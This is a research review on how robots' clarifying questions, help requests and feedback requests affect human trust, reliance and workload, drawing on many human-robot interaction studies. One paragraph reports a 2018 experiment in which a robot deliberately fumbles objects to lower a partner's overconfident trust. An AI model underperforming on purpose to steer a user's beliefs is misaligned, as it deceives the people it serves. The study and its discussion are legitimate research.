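# Robot questions and user trust: when asking for feedback, help or clarification costs confidence

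## What counts as a request, and what does it mean to trust a robot?

Robots and other autonomous systems do much of their work without supervision, but most still need people occasionally. A request is a message that calls for an answer or action from a person, such as a delivery robot calling an operator when it gets stuck on a kerb, or a software agent asking permission before it deletes a file. A request can prevent a mistake, but it also takes time, interrupts the person, and may change how much they trust the system afterwards. Researchers in human-robot interaction and in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have tried to find out when the benefits of asking outweigh the drawbacks.

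Suppose a robot is clearing a kitchen table and its owner tells it to put the bowl in the microwave. There are two bowls, one plastic and one metal, so the robot stops and asks which one to move. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) built a system for almost exactly this case in *Robots That Ask For Help*. Asking matters here because metal in a microwave can wreck the oven or start a fire. They also wanted the robot to ask as little as possible while still getting a chosen share of its tasks right.

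### Four kinds of request, and the alert

The question about the bowls is a clarifying question. The robot can do the job but does not know what its owner meant or prefers. Often a better camera would not supply the answer. *OntoPlan* (2026), which describes a planner for household robots, includes questions such as which book the user was reading yesterday and whether a certain vase is the one Anna gave them.

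The same robot could make other kinds of request. If a bowl has stuck to the tablecloth and the gripper cannot lift it, the robot may ask its owner to pull the bowl free, which is a help request. If the robot knows which bowl to move and can move it, but its makers require permission before it touches anything breakable, it issues an approval prompt. Once the dishes are away, it may ask whether they are in the right places, which is a feedback request.

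Some feedback requests require much more work than others. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) showed participants photographs in which a simulated system had drawn boxes to mark human faces. Some participants only said whether the system had got the photograph right, while others also had to delete the wrong boxes and draw the missing ones.

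An alert calls attention to a condition, as when a robot beeps because a pan on the table is still hot. The alert is also a request if the robot then waits for somebody to take the pan away, but not if it works around the pan.

Published work does not keep these terms distinct. Ren and colleagues describe a robot as asking for "help" when the person only has to pick an option. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) groups together robots that describe a problem and ask for instructions, robots that ask follow-up questions, and robots that offer a few candidate actions to choose from. The categories can also overlap, since "Shall I move the plastic one?" is both a clarifying question and an approval prompt. The distinctions still matter because different requests reveal different things about the system. A help request reveals a limit of its abilities, while an approval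 prompt may not, since a fixed rule can trigger it however capable the system is.

Any request can also be unnecessary, meaning that the system did not need the answer or could not use it. Like false alarms, unnecessary requests can outnumber needed ones when the need is rare. Suppose one instruction in a hundred is truly ambiguous, and the robot asks about all of those and 5% of the clear ones. Over 1,000 instructions, it will ask ten necessary questions and about fifty unnecessary ones. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) attribute much of people's neglect of automation to false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore how rare the condition being detected is when they balance false alarms against misses.

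### What a person learns from being asked

A person who receives a request learns that the robot is unsure, or at least cannot continue alone, and that answering will take some of their time. These two facts can move trust in opposite directions. An owner who sees the robot stop when it is unsure has some reason to think it can handle the task when it keeps going. But the owner bought the robot to save effort, and each question is slight evidence that it won't save any.

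A designer can make a robot's question quicker to answer without changing how much uncertainty it reveals. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) proposes short questions about a single visible attribute, on the grounds that people readily recall features such as colour and shape. A robot that asks "Is it the blue one?" reveals as much uncertainty as one that asks a long question about the bowl's position and contents, but the user can answer more quickly.

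A request may also convey something nobody intended. Clarification is one of the main ways people repair misunderstandings, but *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) points out that clarification requests can themselves be misunderstood, perhaps more often and more seriously when a robot makes them. For example, a robot that asks which of two windows to break implies that it is willing to break one.

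### Trust, reliance and disuse

Much of the research takes its definition of trust from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws on work about trust between people as well as trust in machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. If the owner knew that the robot would pick the plastic bowl, or did not care what happened to the microwave, they would not need to trust the robot.

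Lee and See place this attitude in a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Reliance is the behaviour, such as following a system's output or leaving a task to it. Trust encourages reliance but does not guarantee it. A person who trusts a machine may still not use it because they have no time to start it, are more confident in their own ability, or find that the effort of using it outweighs the benefit.

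The last of these makes requests awkward to study. Suppose the owner can clear the table by hand in six minutes. The robot takes fifteen and asks eight questions, each of which interrupts the owner's phone call. In a year it has never broken anything. The owner sincerely rates their trust in it at six out of seven, but also finds it maddening, and after another week they switch it off. Trust and annoyance are both high, but reliance is zero. A researcher who recorded only whether the robot was running would wrongly conclude that its questions had destroyed trust.

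Parasuraman and Riley call the neglect or underuse of automation "disuse" and overreliance on it "misuse". Lee and See's example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits. For misuse they cite the *Royal Majesty*, a cruise ship whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours and run aground after its navigation system malfunctioned. Disuse implies that the system would have helped. If eight interruptions were a greater burden to the owner than six minutes of clearing, switching the robot off was sensible and was not disuse. The same may be true of an operator who silences a stream of unnecessary requests.

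More trust is better only when the system deserves it. Calibrated trust matches what the system can do; overtrust exceeds it and distrust falls short. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) observed distrust when people stopped a robot from picking up a wine glass that it was fully able to handle. They also considered a robot that was likely to drop the glass. Their arm could not speak, so their software had it deliberately fumble some plastic bottles to lower an overconfident partner's trust before it reached for the glass. A spoken question might have had the same effect without the deliberate failures. If requests lower trust in a system that often fails, they may help the user.

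Lee and See add that trust can be more or less specific. An owner may trust the robot as a whole, or trust it with plates but not with glasses. Requests could plausibly make trust more specific, since an owner whose robot asks about bowls but never about plates can learn to watch it when it handles bowls.

They also say that trust in a system rests on how people judge its performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works, and whether that suits the task) and its purpose (why its designers built it). A request can affect these judgements in different ways. "Which bowl?" counts slightly against the robot's performance, because a better robot might have known. It can count in favour of its process, because checking before acting is a sound way to work, and in favour of its purpose if the owner takes it as a sign that the makers cared about the owner's wishes. It could also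 count against purpose if the owner suspects that the company is collecting data. Which effect is strongest presumably depends on the person, the stakes and how many questions came before.

### How researchers measure trust

Trust is an attitude, so researchers can't observe it directly. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, found thirty ways to measure it, and the choice among them can determine what a study of robots' requests can detect.

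Most studies measure trust with questionnaires. Chen and colleagues used a version of Bonnie Muir's questionnaire with four questions: how far people can predict the robot's behaviour, how far they can count on it to do its job, how much faith they have that it will cope with similar situations in future, and how much they trust it overall. People answer on a seven-point scale, and the researchers average the answers. The questionnaire is short enough to repeat after every object on the table. But three of the four questions are about performance, so people have little chance to report that they admired the robot's habit of checking.

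Kohn and colleagues find that the most used published questionnaire is the one by Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. Its twelve statements treat trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, and some concern deception and harm. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, in *Trust in Automation* (2025), note that Jian and colleagues tested single words but published statements, without reporting how they turned the words into statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (2019), examined whether the questionnaire biases people towards favourable answers. Kohn and colleagues list such a bias among its weaknesses, along with low sensitivity, so it could miss a modest fall in trust.

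Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire is broader, with 25 statements covering reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. Few experiments have room for all 25. Honeycutt and colleagues adapted three, on whether the system performs reliably, whether its output is as good as a highly competent person's, and whether it is easy to follow what it does. These three don't measure faith or personal attachment. Many researchers write their own questions instead of using a published scale, and often ask only how much the participant trusts the system.

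Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* that many questionnaires mix trust as an attitude with trust as a willingness to take a risk, which makes studies hard to compare. Kohn and colleagues warn that a questionnaire in the middle of a task can also change the task and make people do it worse. This is a particular problem for research on how interruptions affect trust, because the questionnaire is itself an interruption. Waiting until the end of the task avoids this, but the answers then rely on memory.

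Estimates of accuracy are simpler than trust ratings. Honeycutt and colleagues asked participants after each round of photographs what percentage the system had got right. The true figure was 80%, so an answer of 70% is wrong by ten points, whereas a trust rating of five out of seven has no correct value to compare it with. That makes estimates useful for studying calibration, but they measure belief about performance, which can differ from trust. Somebody can know that a robot is right 80% of the time and still trust it very little with a metal bowl and a microwave.

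Whether people accept a system's output, check it, take over from it or hand it a task seems to be a firmer measure of trust, but this behaviour also reflects the stakes. In Chen and colleagues' table-clearing game, participants scored nothing if they stepped in. If they let the robot try, they gained 3 points when it cleared the wine glass and lost 9 when it dropped it. For a can of fish, they gained 2 or lost 4. If *p* is the robot's chance of success, letting it try the glass has a positive expected score when 3*p* − 9(1 − *p*) is above zero, which means *p* must be above 75%. For the can, the threshold is about 67%. A participant who puts the robot's chances at 70% with either object should therefore leave it the can but move the glass themselves, even though they trust it equally with both.

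Workload also distorts behaviour, since a busy operator may leave a system alone because they have no time to check it. Stites and colleagues note that two people can make the same decision to rely on a system when only one of them thinks it trustworthy. It is therefore unsurprising that measures of reported trust and behaviour often disagree. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) cites one study in which the two were closely related and others in which they differed considerably. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025) recommends collecting both, which seems right as long as nobody treats them as interchangeable.

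The standard questionnaire for workload, meaning the mental effort and time pressure that a person reports, is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, the effort it took, how well they did and how frustrated they felt. Researchers usually combine the six ratings into one score. The frustration item asks partly about irritation and annoyance, so these feelings affect the total. If a study reports only the total, readers cannot tell whether a robot's questions made the work harder or only annoyed people.

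### The claim to be tested

The common worry about robots that ask too much runs together three claims, and they need different evidence.

- Requests lower trust. To test this, researchers have to compare people who get requests with people who do not, using systems that perform equally well, and they have to measure trust itself. A rise in workload or irritation would not settle it.
- There is a number of requests beyond which trust falls. A comparison of some questions with none cannot reveal such a number. The experiment has to try several frequencies, and trust has to hold up to some point and then drop; if it slides steadily from the first question onwards, there is no threshold to find.
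- Interruption leads operators to stop using the system. This is about behaviour, and it could be true even if requests left trust untouched. The owner who switched off a robot they rated six out of seven would be an instance of it.

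## Does being asked for feedback lower trust?

The most direct tests of whether requests lower trust have used requests for feedback, which designers like because the answers can improve the system. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found that people who corrected a system trusted it less. The researchers had expected people to think better of a system they had helped to train, at least when it improved in response.

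### Correcting a face detector

The experiment had 153 participants, all recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They did the same face-marking task that the researchers used in 2026, with 90 photographs in three rounds of 30. The researchers made the supposed AI system's boxes by hand and put mistakes into 18 of the photographs. In roughly half of these, a box surrounded something that was not a face, and in the rest, a face had no box.

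All participants judged whether the system was right or wrong about each photograph, and about half also had to correct the boxes. The researchers told these participants that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds each time while it supposedly did. They told everyone else that their answers would go to the research team at the end. They also varied when the 18 errors appeared. For some participants the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 80% to 90% over the three rounds, for others it fell from 90% to 70%, and for the rest it stayed at 80%.

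Correctors gave the system lower trust ratings at the end than people who had corrected nothing (F(1,147) = 7.61, p < 0.01). The difference between the groups accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust (effect size 0.049). With two groups of nearly equal size, that is a gap of a little under half a standard deviation, so many correctors still trusted the system more than the average non-corrector did. Correctors also thought the system was less accurate (F(1,147) = 6.99, effect size 0.035), although both groups had seen the same number of errors.

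The researchers had predicted that correcting the system would raise trust if its accuracy then rose and lower trust if accuracy stayed flat or fell. They found no sign of this pattern, and people who corrected the system trusted it less even when it seemed to be learning. But the study split 153 people into six groups of about 25, too few to detect anything but a large difference between correcting a system that improves and correcting one that doesn't, so improvement may still have made some difference to trust.

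The experiment tests the effect of correcting the detector, so it isn't evidence that people trust a system less the more often it asks. Both groups answered 90 requests, one for every photograph, and the correctors had more to do only on the 18 photographs with mistakes. Every participant had to respond, so if being asked lowers trust in itself, it would have done so in both groups, and comparing them would not reveal the effect. The researchers also did not vary how much the system asked. Another team did, using Simon, a robot that asked its human teachers questions.

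The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of correcting the system. The people who made corrections believed the system was learning from them, and they sat through two waits that the other group didn't have. Either difference could have affected their ratings of it.

### Memory or nuisance?

Honeycutt and colleagues' preferred explanation is that correcting an error makes it easier to remember. A participant who agrees with the boxes clicks once, while one who spots a missed face has to draw a box around it. Participants who make corrections therefore spend more time on mistakes than the others do, and remember more of them when later asked how well the system did. The researchers also mention a simpler possibility, that participants found correcting a nuisance and held it against the system.

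If memory is responsible, people should trust the system less because they underestimate its accuracy. If nuisance is responsible, trust could fall while estimates of accuracy stayed about right. The 2020 experiment found a fall in both trust and estimated accuracy. This favours memory only slightly, because an irritated person may rate a system lower on everything. The researchers did not measure irritation or workload, or check which errors people remembered. A better test would make some participants redraw boxes that were already correct. This would take as much effort as fixing wrong ones but draw attention to the system's successes, so a fall in trust would point to nuisance.

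*In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) provides some independent support for the idea that trust depends on which of a system's outputs people attend to. The researchers studied active learning, in which a system chooses the examples that people label for it, usually the ones it is least sure about. Their 605 participants trained a simulated classifier to recognise a breed of dog by reviewing its labels on 25 pictures, and then judged its labels on another 25. Everyone answered the same number of requests in training, but some saw only pictures on which the classifier had low confidence, some only high-confidence pictures, and others a mixture.

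| Pictures in training | Labels changed in the test | Trust afterwards (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence only | 22% | 3.98 |
| Random mixture | 17% | 4.50 |
| High confidence only | 11% | 4.87 |

Everyone's test pictures came from the same mixture, and the training had no real effect on the classifier. Still, people who had seen only its hardest cases overruled it twice as often as people who had seen only its easiest ones, and rated it as more deceptive.

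These participants reacted reasonably to what they saw, since the low-confidence pictures carried more wrong labels. But those pictures were an unrepresentative sample of the classifier's work. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of clear pictures and 60% of blurred ones, and asks its owner only about the blurred ones. The owner sees it get 40% wrong, however well it handles the rest. This is awkward for designers, because the system learns most from answers about the cases it is uncertain about. Iuzzolino and colleagues suggest mixing in some easier cases, which would protect trust but would also mean asking questions whose answers are less useful for training.

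### The 2026 follow-up

In July 2026 Honeycutt and colleagues published three further experiments. The first, with 107 participants, used the face detector again but separated correcting its output from being told that it was learning, which the 2020 design had combined. Half the participants corrected the boxes and half only judged them. Within each half, the researchers told some people that the system was learning from their answers and others that the answers were for quality control. The detector's accuracy stayed at 80% throughout.

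Believing that the system was learning had no detectable effect on trust or perceived accuracy, which makes it less likely that the promise of learning, or the waits that came with it, explains the 2020 result. But correcting had no significant effect on trust either. Its effect on perceived accuracy narrowly missed significance (F(1,103) = 3.71; the paper gives p as 0.050, although that F value implies about 0.057). The only significant difference was that correctors took a more negative view of how the system had changed over the three rounds than people who only judged (F(1,103) = 3.95), and that result only just passed the usual cut-off.

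Honeycutt and colleagues write in their abstract that corrective feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, and they repeat the claim about trust in their introduction. That was true in the 2020 experiment but not in their new analysis.

This null result does not count much against the original finding, because the experiment was small. If correcting a system lowers trust by as much as it seemed to in 2020, a comparison of this size would still miss the effect about one time in three. However, the researchers reused their 2020 data for two of the four groups: people who corrected a system they believed was learning, and people who only judged a system they did not believe was learning. Roughly half the data came from an experiment that had already found the effect, which if anything should have made it easier to find again.

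No other research group appears to have repeated the face-detector experiment by late 2026. The evidence that correcting lowers trust therefore comes from a single sample of 153 people. A partly overlapping follow-up by the same three researchers did not reproduce the effect on trust.

### Does it matter whether the errors are a matter of opinion?

The other two experiments used text. A simple classifier sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, and highlighted the five words that most influenced each decision. It was right 80% of the time. The researchers had built in some flaws for people to notice, such as treating the word "hardware" as a sign of history. One group reviewed the results for quality control, with no suggestion that the system would learn. A second group corrected the classifier's choice of subject and rated the highlighted words, believing it would learn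 from their feedback. A third did the same and also edited the list of words.

Neither experiment found any effect of feedback on trust, perceived accuracy or the perceived relevance of the highlighted words. The first had 144 participants from Mechanical Turk. The second had 94 computer science students and varied the order of the passages, in case the original order had made the classifier seem to improve. The results for trust were F(2,141) = 0.846 and F(2,101) = 1.509, neither close to significance.

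Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference between faces and text to how subjective each task is. A region of a photograph either contains a face or does not, so correcting the detector means fixing a faulty machine's mistakes. People can disagree about which five words best mark a passage as history, so editing the list feels more like teaching the system to think as they do. The researchers point out that earlier studies in which people liked giving feedback mostly involved preferences, such as adjusting a system that recommends things to read.

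This is plausible, but these experiments give it little support. As the researchers acknowledge, they never varied subjectivity while holding the rest of the task constant. The text task also came with explanations, had half as many items and used a different kind of correction. The explanation also assumes an effect on trust in the face task but not in the text task. The 2026 data show no effect in either, so the contrast depends on the 2020 result. The text experiments, with about 48 and 31 people in each group, were also too small to rule out an effect as large as the one seen in 2020.

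The memory explanation may account for the text results even if subjectivity played no part. People who edited the word lists did so both for passages the classifier had sorted correctly and for those it had got wrong, so their extra effort wasn't focused on its mistakes. People who only corrected the subject did hardly more than the comparison group, because with two subjects to choose from, saying that "history" is wrong already gives the right answer. If correcting lowers trust by making errors memorable, neither group should have shown much of a drop. The nuisance explanation fits these results less well, because editing word lists is tedious and yet the people who did it trusted the classifier no less than anyone else, though a feeling of control may have made up for the tedium.

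Task difficulty is another possible explanation, besides subjectivity. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites an experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues in which people thought a model less accurate when it failed at tasks described as "easy" than when it failed at tasks described as "difficult" or "impossible". Almost anyone can find a face in a photograph, so a detector that misses one looks incompetent, while putting a paragraph in the wrong textbook may seem an understandable mistake. This could explain why people in the 2026 experiments thought the face detector was getting worse and the text classifier was getting better, whatever feedback they gave, although the accuracy of both was constant. It does not explain why people who corrected the detector in 2020 trusted it less than others who saw the same missed faces, so something about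 correcting itself must also matter.

### When people welcome the chance to correct

Other research seems to point the opposite way. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how well real high-school students had done in a maths test, with a bonus for accuracy. The researchers offered participants a statistical model and told them its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, but 76% did when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

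The amount of control hardly mattered, as long as people had some. In a second study, with 816 participants, 47% chose the model when they could not change its predictions, compared with 71% when they could move each prediction by 10 percentiles and 68% when they could move it by only 2, a trivial change to a model with errors of 17.5. Those with a limit of 2 percentiles moved the predictions by only 1.33 on average.

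A third study looked at people after they had used the model for ten predictions. Those who could adjust it were more satisfied with the process, though not significantly more confident in it. After learning how large their errors were, 30% of them chose to use the model without adjustments in the next round, compared with 12% of people who had never been able to adjust it. They also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. This may be partly because people in the other group had made no predictions of their own, and so had not learned how inaccurate theirs would be.

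Correcting a face detector lowered trust, but adjusting a forecast made people keener to use the model. This may be partly because Dietvorst and colleagues mostly measured reliance rather than trust. People might choose an adjustable model because they don't trust it and want to be able to overrule it. But that doesn't fully explain the difference, because people's confidence in the model also rose relative to their confidence in themselves.

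The tasks also differ in ways that fit the memory explanation. Someone adjusting a forecast does not know whether it is wrong, because the student's real score is hidden, so adjusting it does not make a particular failure memorable. A corrector in the face experiment dealt with 18 obvious failures one after another. The forecasters' changes also immediately affected predictions that determined their own pay, whereas the correctors' work was unpaid and meant to improve later rounds.

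Perhaps most important, the forecasters could choose whether to adjust anything, while the correctors had to give corrections. Honeycutt and colleagues (2020) raised this as a limit of their design, since many real systems let users give feedback only when they want to. In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) tried to compare optional and compulsory requests. They invited some people to label three pictures of faces for an emotion-reading system and allowed them to skip the task, while requiring others to do it. The comparison failed because 96% of the people who were free to skip thought they had to take part, and every one of them did the labelling. It is therefore still unclear whether optional requests reduce trust less than compulsory ones. The result does suggest that designers who add a "skip" button cannot assume users will feel free to press it.

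### Asking and then ignoring the answer

Asking people for feedback also leads them to expect that it will be used. Honeycutt and colleagues based their original prediction on research on human groups. They cite a 1995 study by Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza in which team members trusted their leader more if the leader considered their input, and a 1996 study by Van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke that found something similar for decision procedures. In both, people who gave their views and saw them ignored became less trusting. For software, Honeycutt and colleagues cite work by Stumpf and others in which users whose feedback seemed to change nothing were more frustrated than if they had been unable to give any, though this finding is about frustration rather than trust.

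The 2020 face-detector experiment is a partial test. People who corrected a system that stayed at 80% had some reason to suspect their work was being wasted. They agreed less strongly that the system used their information correctly than people whose system improved (a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations), but the researchers found no matching difference in trust. Apparently, people noticed whether their corrections were helping but didn't let this affect their overall rating much.

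But the experiment never made it clear to participants that the system had ignored their feedback. In the 2026 version, people who believed the system was learning gave an average of 4.7 out of 7 when asked whether it used their feedback correctly, although it had used none. Ignored feedback would be easier to notice with a household robot. If it asks where the forks go and puts them in the wrong drawer the next morning, its owner will know that answering was pointless. This would probably lower trust, as it does between people, but there is little evidence for machines.

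### Being invited to give feedback at all

In *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), Cheng Chen and S. Shyam Sundar invited only some of their 597 participants to give feedback, so their experiment comes closer to testing whether being asked matters in itself. They also varied whether the AI system performed equally well for people of different races. The invitation made people feel more in control, and this feeling was associated with greater willingness to act on the system's output.

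People who saw an unbiased system ask for feedback were less inclined to adopt it in future, Chen explains in Elon University's *Chris Chen explores how racial diversity cues and user feedback shape trust*. The effect appeared mainly among White participants, who took the request as a sign that the system was less useful. When the system was biased, and so obviously needed correction, asking for feedback made no significant difference to whether people would use it.

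The drop was in people's intention to use the system, which is closer to reliance than to trust as an attitude, and it was concentrated in one group of users. Still, the result fits the idea that people treat a system's request as evidence about the system. When someone has just watched a system get everything right, its request for help finding a problem gives them their first reason to suspect one.

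## Is a robot that asks trusted less than one that guesses or fails in silence?

Robots mostly make requests because something has gone wrong or is about to. If a robot doesn't ask, it still has to do something, such as guess what its owner wants or stop where it is. So whether asking lowers trust depends on how people would have reacted to the guess or the stop.

Asking might make the robot look incompetent, or it might show that the robot knows its limits. Ahn, Gonzalez Arenas and colleagues (2024) described both possibilities in *VADER* and ran an experiment to test which was correct.

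### Asking someone to move the chairs

The software uses a camera to check whether each step of a robot's plan has worked. If a step fails, a language model selects the next action, which may be to ask another robot or a nearby person for help. In the experiment, 19 volunteers stood in an office kitchen while a robot set off to clear a table, with two chairs blocking its way. Each volunteer met one version of the robot that asked for help with the chairs and another that gave up without asking.

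After each round, the volunteers rated eight statements on a seven-point scale. Two were about trusting the robot, with this task and with similar ones, and another was about wanting to work with it again. Ahn and colleagues found no significant difference on any of these three. The only significant difference on the questionnaire was that people felt better able to help the robot when it had asked them to (4.42 against 1.53). The researchers concluded that asking had not made the robot seem incompetent.

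The experiment was much too small to support that conclusion. One volunteer did not finish the questionnaires, which left 18. Because they were testing eight statements, the researchers counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.006, instead of the usual 0.05. That guards against chance findings but makes real differences harder to detect. With 18 people and this cut-off, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average gap between a person's two ratings was nearly a full standard deviation. It would miss a gap of half a standard deviation about four times in five.

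The results also suggest that the questionnaire was insensitive. The robot that asked always finished clearing the table and the other one gave up, yet people's ratings of whether the robot had succeeded did not differ significantly. A questionnaire that missed this difference was unlikely to detect a modest change in trust. Volunteers even tended to agree more that the robot had asked for help "in a timely fashion" when it had not asked at all. The researchers acknowledge that some of their statements wrongly implied that both robots would ask.

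The two robots differed in more than asking, so a bigger sample alone would not have isolated the effect of asking. The robot that asked took over 15 minutes, compared with about 5 for the other, and spent most of that time waiting for the language model to reply. Finishing the job should raise trust, while ten extra minutes of waiting should lower it. Similar ratings could mean that asking made no difference, or that asking and waiting lowered trust about as much as success raised it.

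### What silence costs

There is better evidence that people dislike a robot that fails and says nothing. In *REX*, Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024) showed 162 online participants four versions of a short story about a household robot that could not do what its user had asked. In one version, the robot did nothing and gave no explanation. In the other three, it tried an alternative and explained itself in varying detail.

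People trusted the inactive robot least, and the differences between versions were large (F(3,467.5) = 79.59, with trust measured by the questionnaire from Jian and colleagues). Participants judged doing nothing appropriate in only 25% of responses, compared with 77% for acting and fully explaining why. They saw inaction as neglect, and one wrote that it "makes the user feel disregarded".

The robot's alternatives were often guesses. In one story, the user asks for a drink without saying which, and the robot picks one based on the user's habits and known preferences. A clarifying question would have been an obvious choice here, but none of the four robots asked one. The study shows that people prefer a robot that guesses and explains its guess to one that does nothing and says nothing. It doesn't show whether they would have preferred a question to both, or how they would react to a robot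 that stopped and gave its reasons.

Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, studied wrong guesses and freezing as separate failures. Their 326 participants watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the trash. Before and after the first video, participants bet $2 on either the robot's next attempt or a coin toss, and said how confident they were. The researchers combined each bet and confidence rating into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot).

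| What the robot did first | Change in score if it then stopped | Change in score if it then succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Threw away a stapler | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Threw away a reusable thermos | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Nothing wrong | – | +1.31 |

On average, freezing lowered people's confidence more than picking the wrong object did. But only about 30 people saw each video, and the evidence that the five failures differed was weak after correcting for multiple tests (adjusted p = 0.068). The thermos result is also hard to interpret, because 42% of that video's viewers thought the robot had done its job.

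The right-hand column is more relevant to requests, because a robot that asks has to pause. The closest case in the experiment is the robot that froze for 15 seconds and then succeeded. People's confidence in it rose about as much as their confidence in the robot that succeeded straight away, and Violette and colleagues found no significant differences anywhere in that column. People apparently forgive a pause if the job gets done. However, nobody had to help the robot during this pause, and the bets measured only whether people expected it to succeed. People might also have been less forgiving if the stapler in the trash had belonged to them.

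*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) describes a similar pattern in construction-style tasks, where success quickly raised trust and failure sharply reduced it. Expressive behaviour after an error restored some trust but did not make up for poor performance.

Trust may also depend on who rescues the task. Reig, Carter and colleagues (2021), in *Flailing, Hailing, Prevailing*, found that people trusted a multi-robot system more when a robot recovered from its own failure than when a second robot took over. The takeovers included cases where the second robot noticed the failure and stepped in uncalled, so the result may reflect an objection to the replacement rather than a penalty for calling for help. People might also react differently when the robot asks them for help, because they then take part in the recovery.

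### Admitting a limit

If people value a robot that can detect its limits, they should trust it more when it detects a problem early. In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) showed 186 people three videos of a robot failing to add a screw to a kit of gearbox parts. In one video, the robot said only that it could not complete its task. In another, it said which step had failed. In the third, it detected the problem before attempting the step, and said what was wrong and what it would be unable to do.

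Average trust, on a version of Muir's questionnaire, was highest for the early warning (4.47 out of 7), followed by the explanation afterwards (4.08) and the bare announcement (3.66). Ratings of the robot's intelligence followed the same order. The robot never succeeded, so differences in success can't explain these ratings.

The early warning was also more informative, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its timing from that of its content. When the screw bin was empty, 63% of people who heard the warning correctly identified the cause, compared with 38% of those who heard the later explanation and 24% of those who heard only that the robot had failed. The experimenter also caused the problems by interfering with the workspace, for instance by moving the screws, so the robot was reporting a fault in its surroundings. People might respond less well to a robot that reports its own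 limitation, such as being unable to grip a bowl.

In *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance*, Cameron, Loh and colleagues (2016) tested a request for help in which the robot admitted a weakness. Their robot guides visitors around a building at the University of Sheffield but cannot press lift buttons. The researchers showed 364 people one of four 90-second videos in which the robot asked a visitor to press them. In one video, the robot also said that it couldn't quite reach the buttons. In another, it gave the purpose of the request, such as calling the lift. The third video included both statements, and the fourth included neither.

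People who heard the limitation liked the robot more (3.77 against 3.24 out of 5) and found it much clearer what they were supposed to do. They were also slightly more willing to use the robot (4.57 against 4.26 out of 7). Stating the purpose raised liking a little but made no significant difference to willingness. The willingness scale covered whether the robot seemed fun to use and whether people would use it in an unfamiliar building. Despite the paper's title, the researchers did not measure whether people would help the robot.

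Neither addition significantly affected trust, whether Cameron and colleagues measured it as belief in the robot's honesty and loyalty or in its competence. This null result deserves more weight than the one from the office kitchen because, with about 180 people on each side of the comparison, the researchers would probably have detected a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Admitting a limitation seems to make a robot more likeable without making it look much less competent.

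All four robots asked for help, though, so the experiment can't show how the request itself affected trust. When the robot admitted its limitation, it also told the visitor it was a good thing they were there to press the button, and that may be what people liked. Visitors could probably already see the limitation, too. If people treat a request as evidence about the robot, one that reveals what they can already see should hardly change their opinion. A robot with two working arms might lose more trust by asking for help with a button.

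### Asking compared with carrying on

In *Help, Anyone?* (Bajones, Weiss and Vincze, 2016), 38 people built Lego models in pairs while a robot carried bricks and instructions between them. In the middle part of the session, an experimenter secretly steering the robot made every second movement go wrong. The robot then said what the problem was and asked for a push. The researchers concluded that malfunctions people could fix themselves did not seem to make them rate the robot as less intelligent or less likeable, although they had expected both ratings to fall. They did not measure trust, and had no comparison in which the robot broke down without asking for help.

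*Better Faulty than Sorry*, by Engelhardt, Hansson and Leite, compared asking with carrying on after an error, and asking was rated slightly worse. In the study, 33 students played a card game with a small humanoid robot that was set up to mishear three of the cards. It then either said "OK" and moved on, apologised and moved on, or asked the student to repeat the card. On average, students rated its intelligence 3.7 out of 5 when it said "OK", 3.4 when it asked and 3.1 when it apologised.

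With 11 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.3, and the researchers ran no significance tests. They also noticed that many students repeated the misheard card without being asked, so an "OK" could sound as if the robot had now understood. All three robots read back each card and asked whether they had heard it correctly, so the comparison was actually between a robot that asked one question and a robot that asked two.

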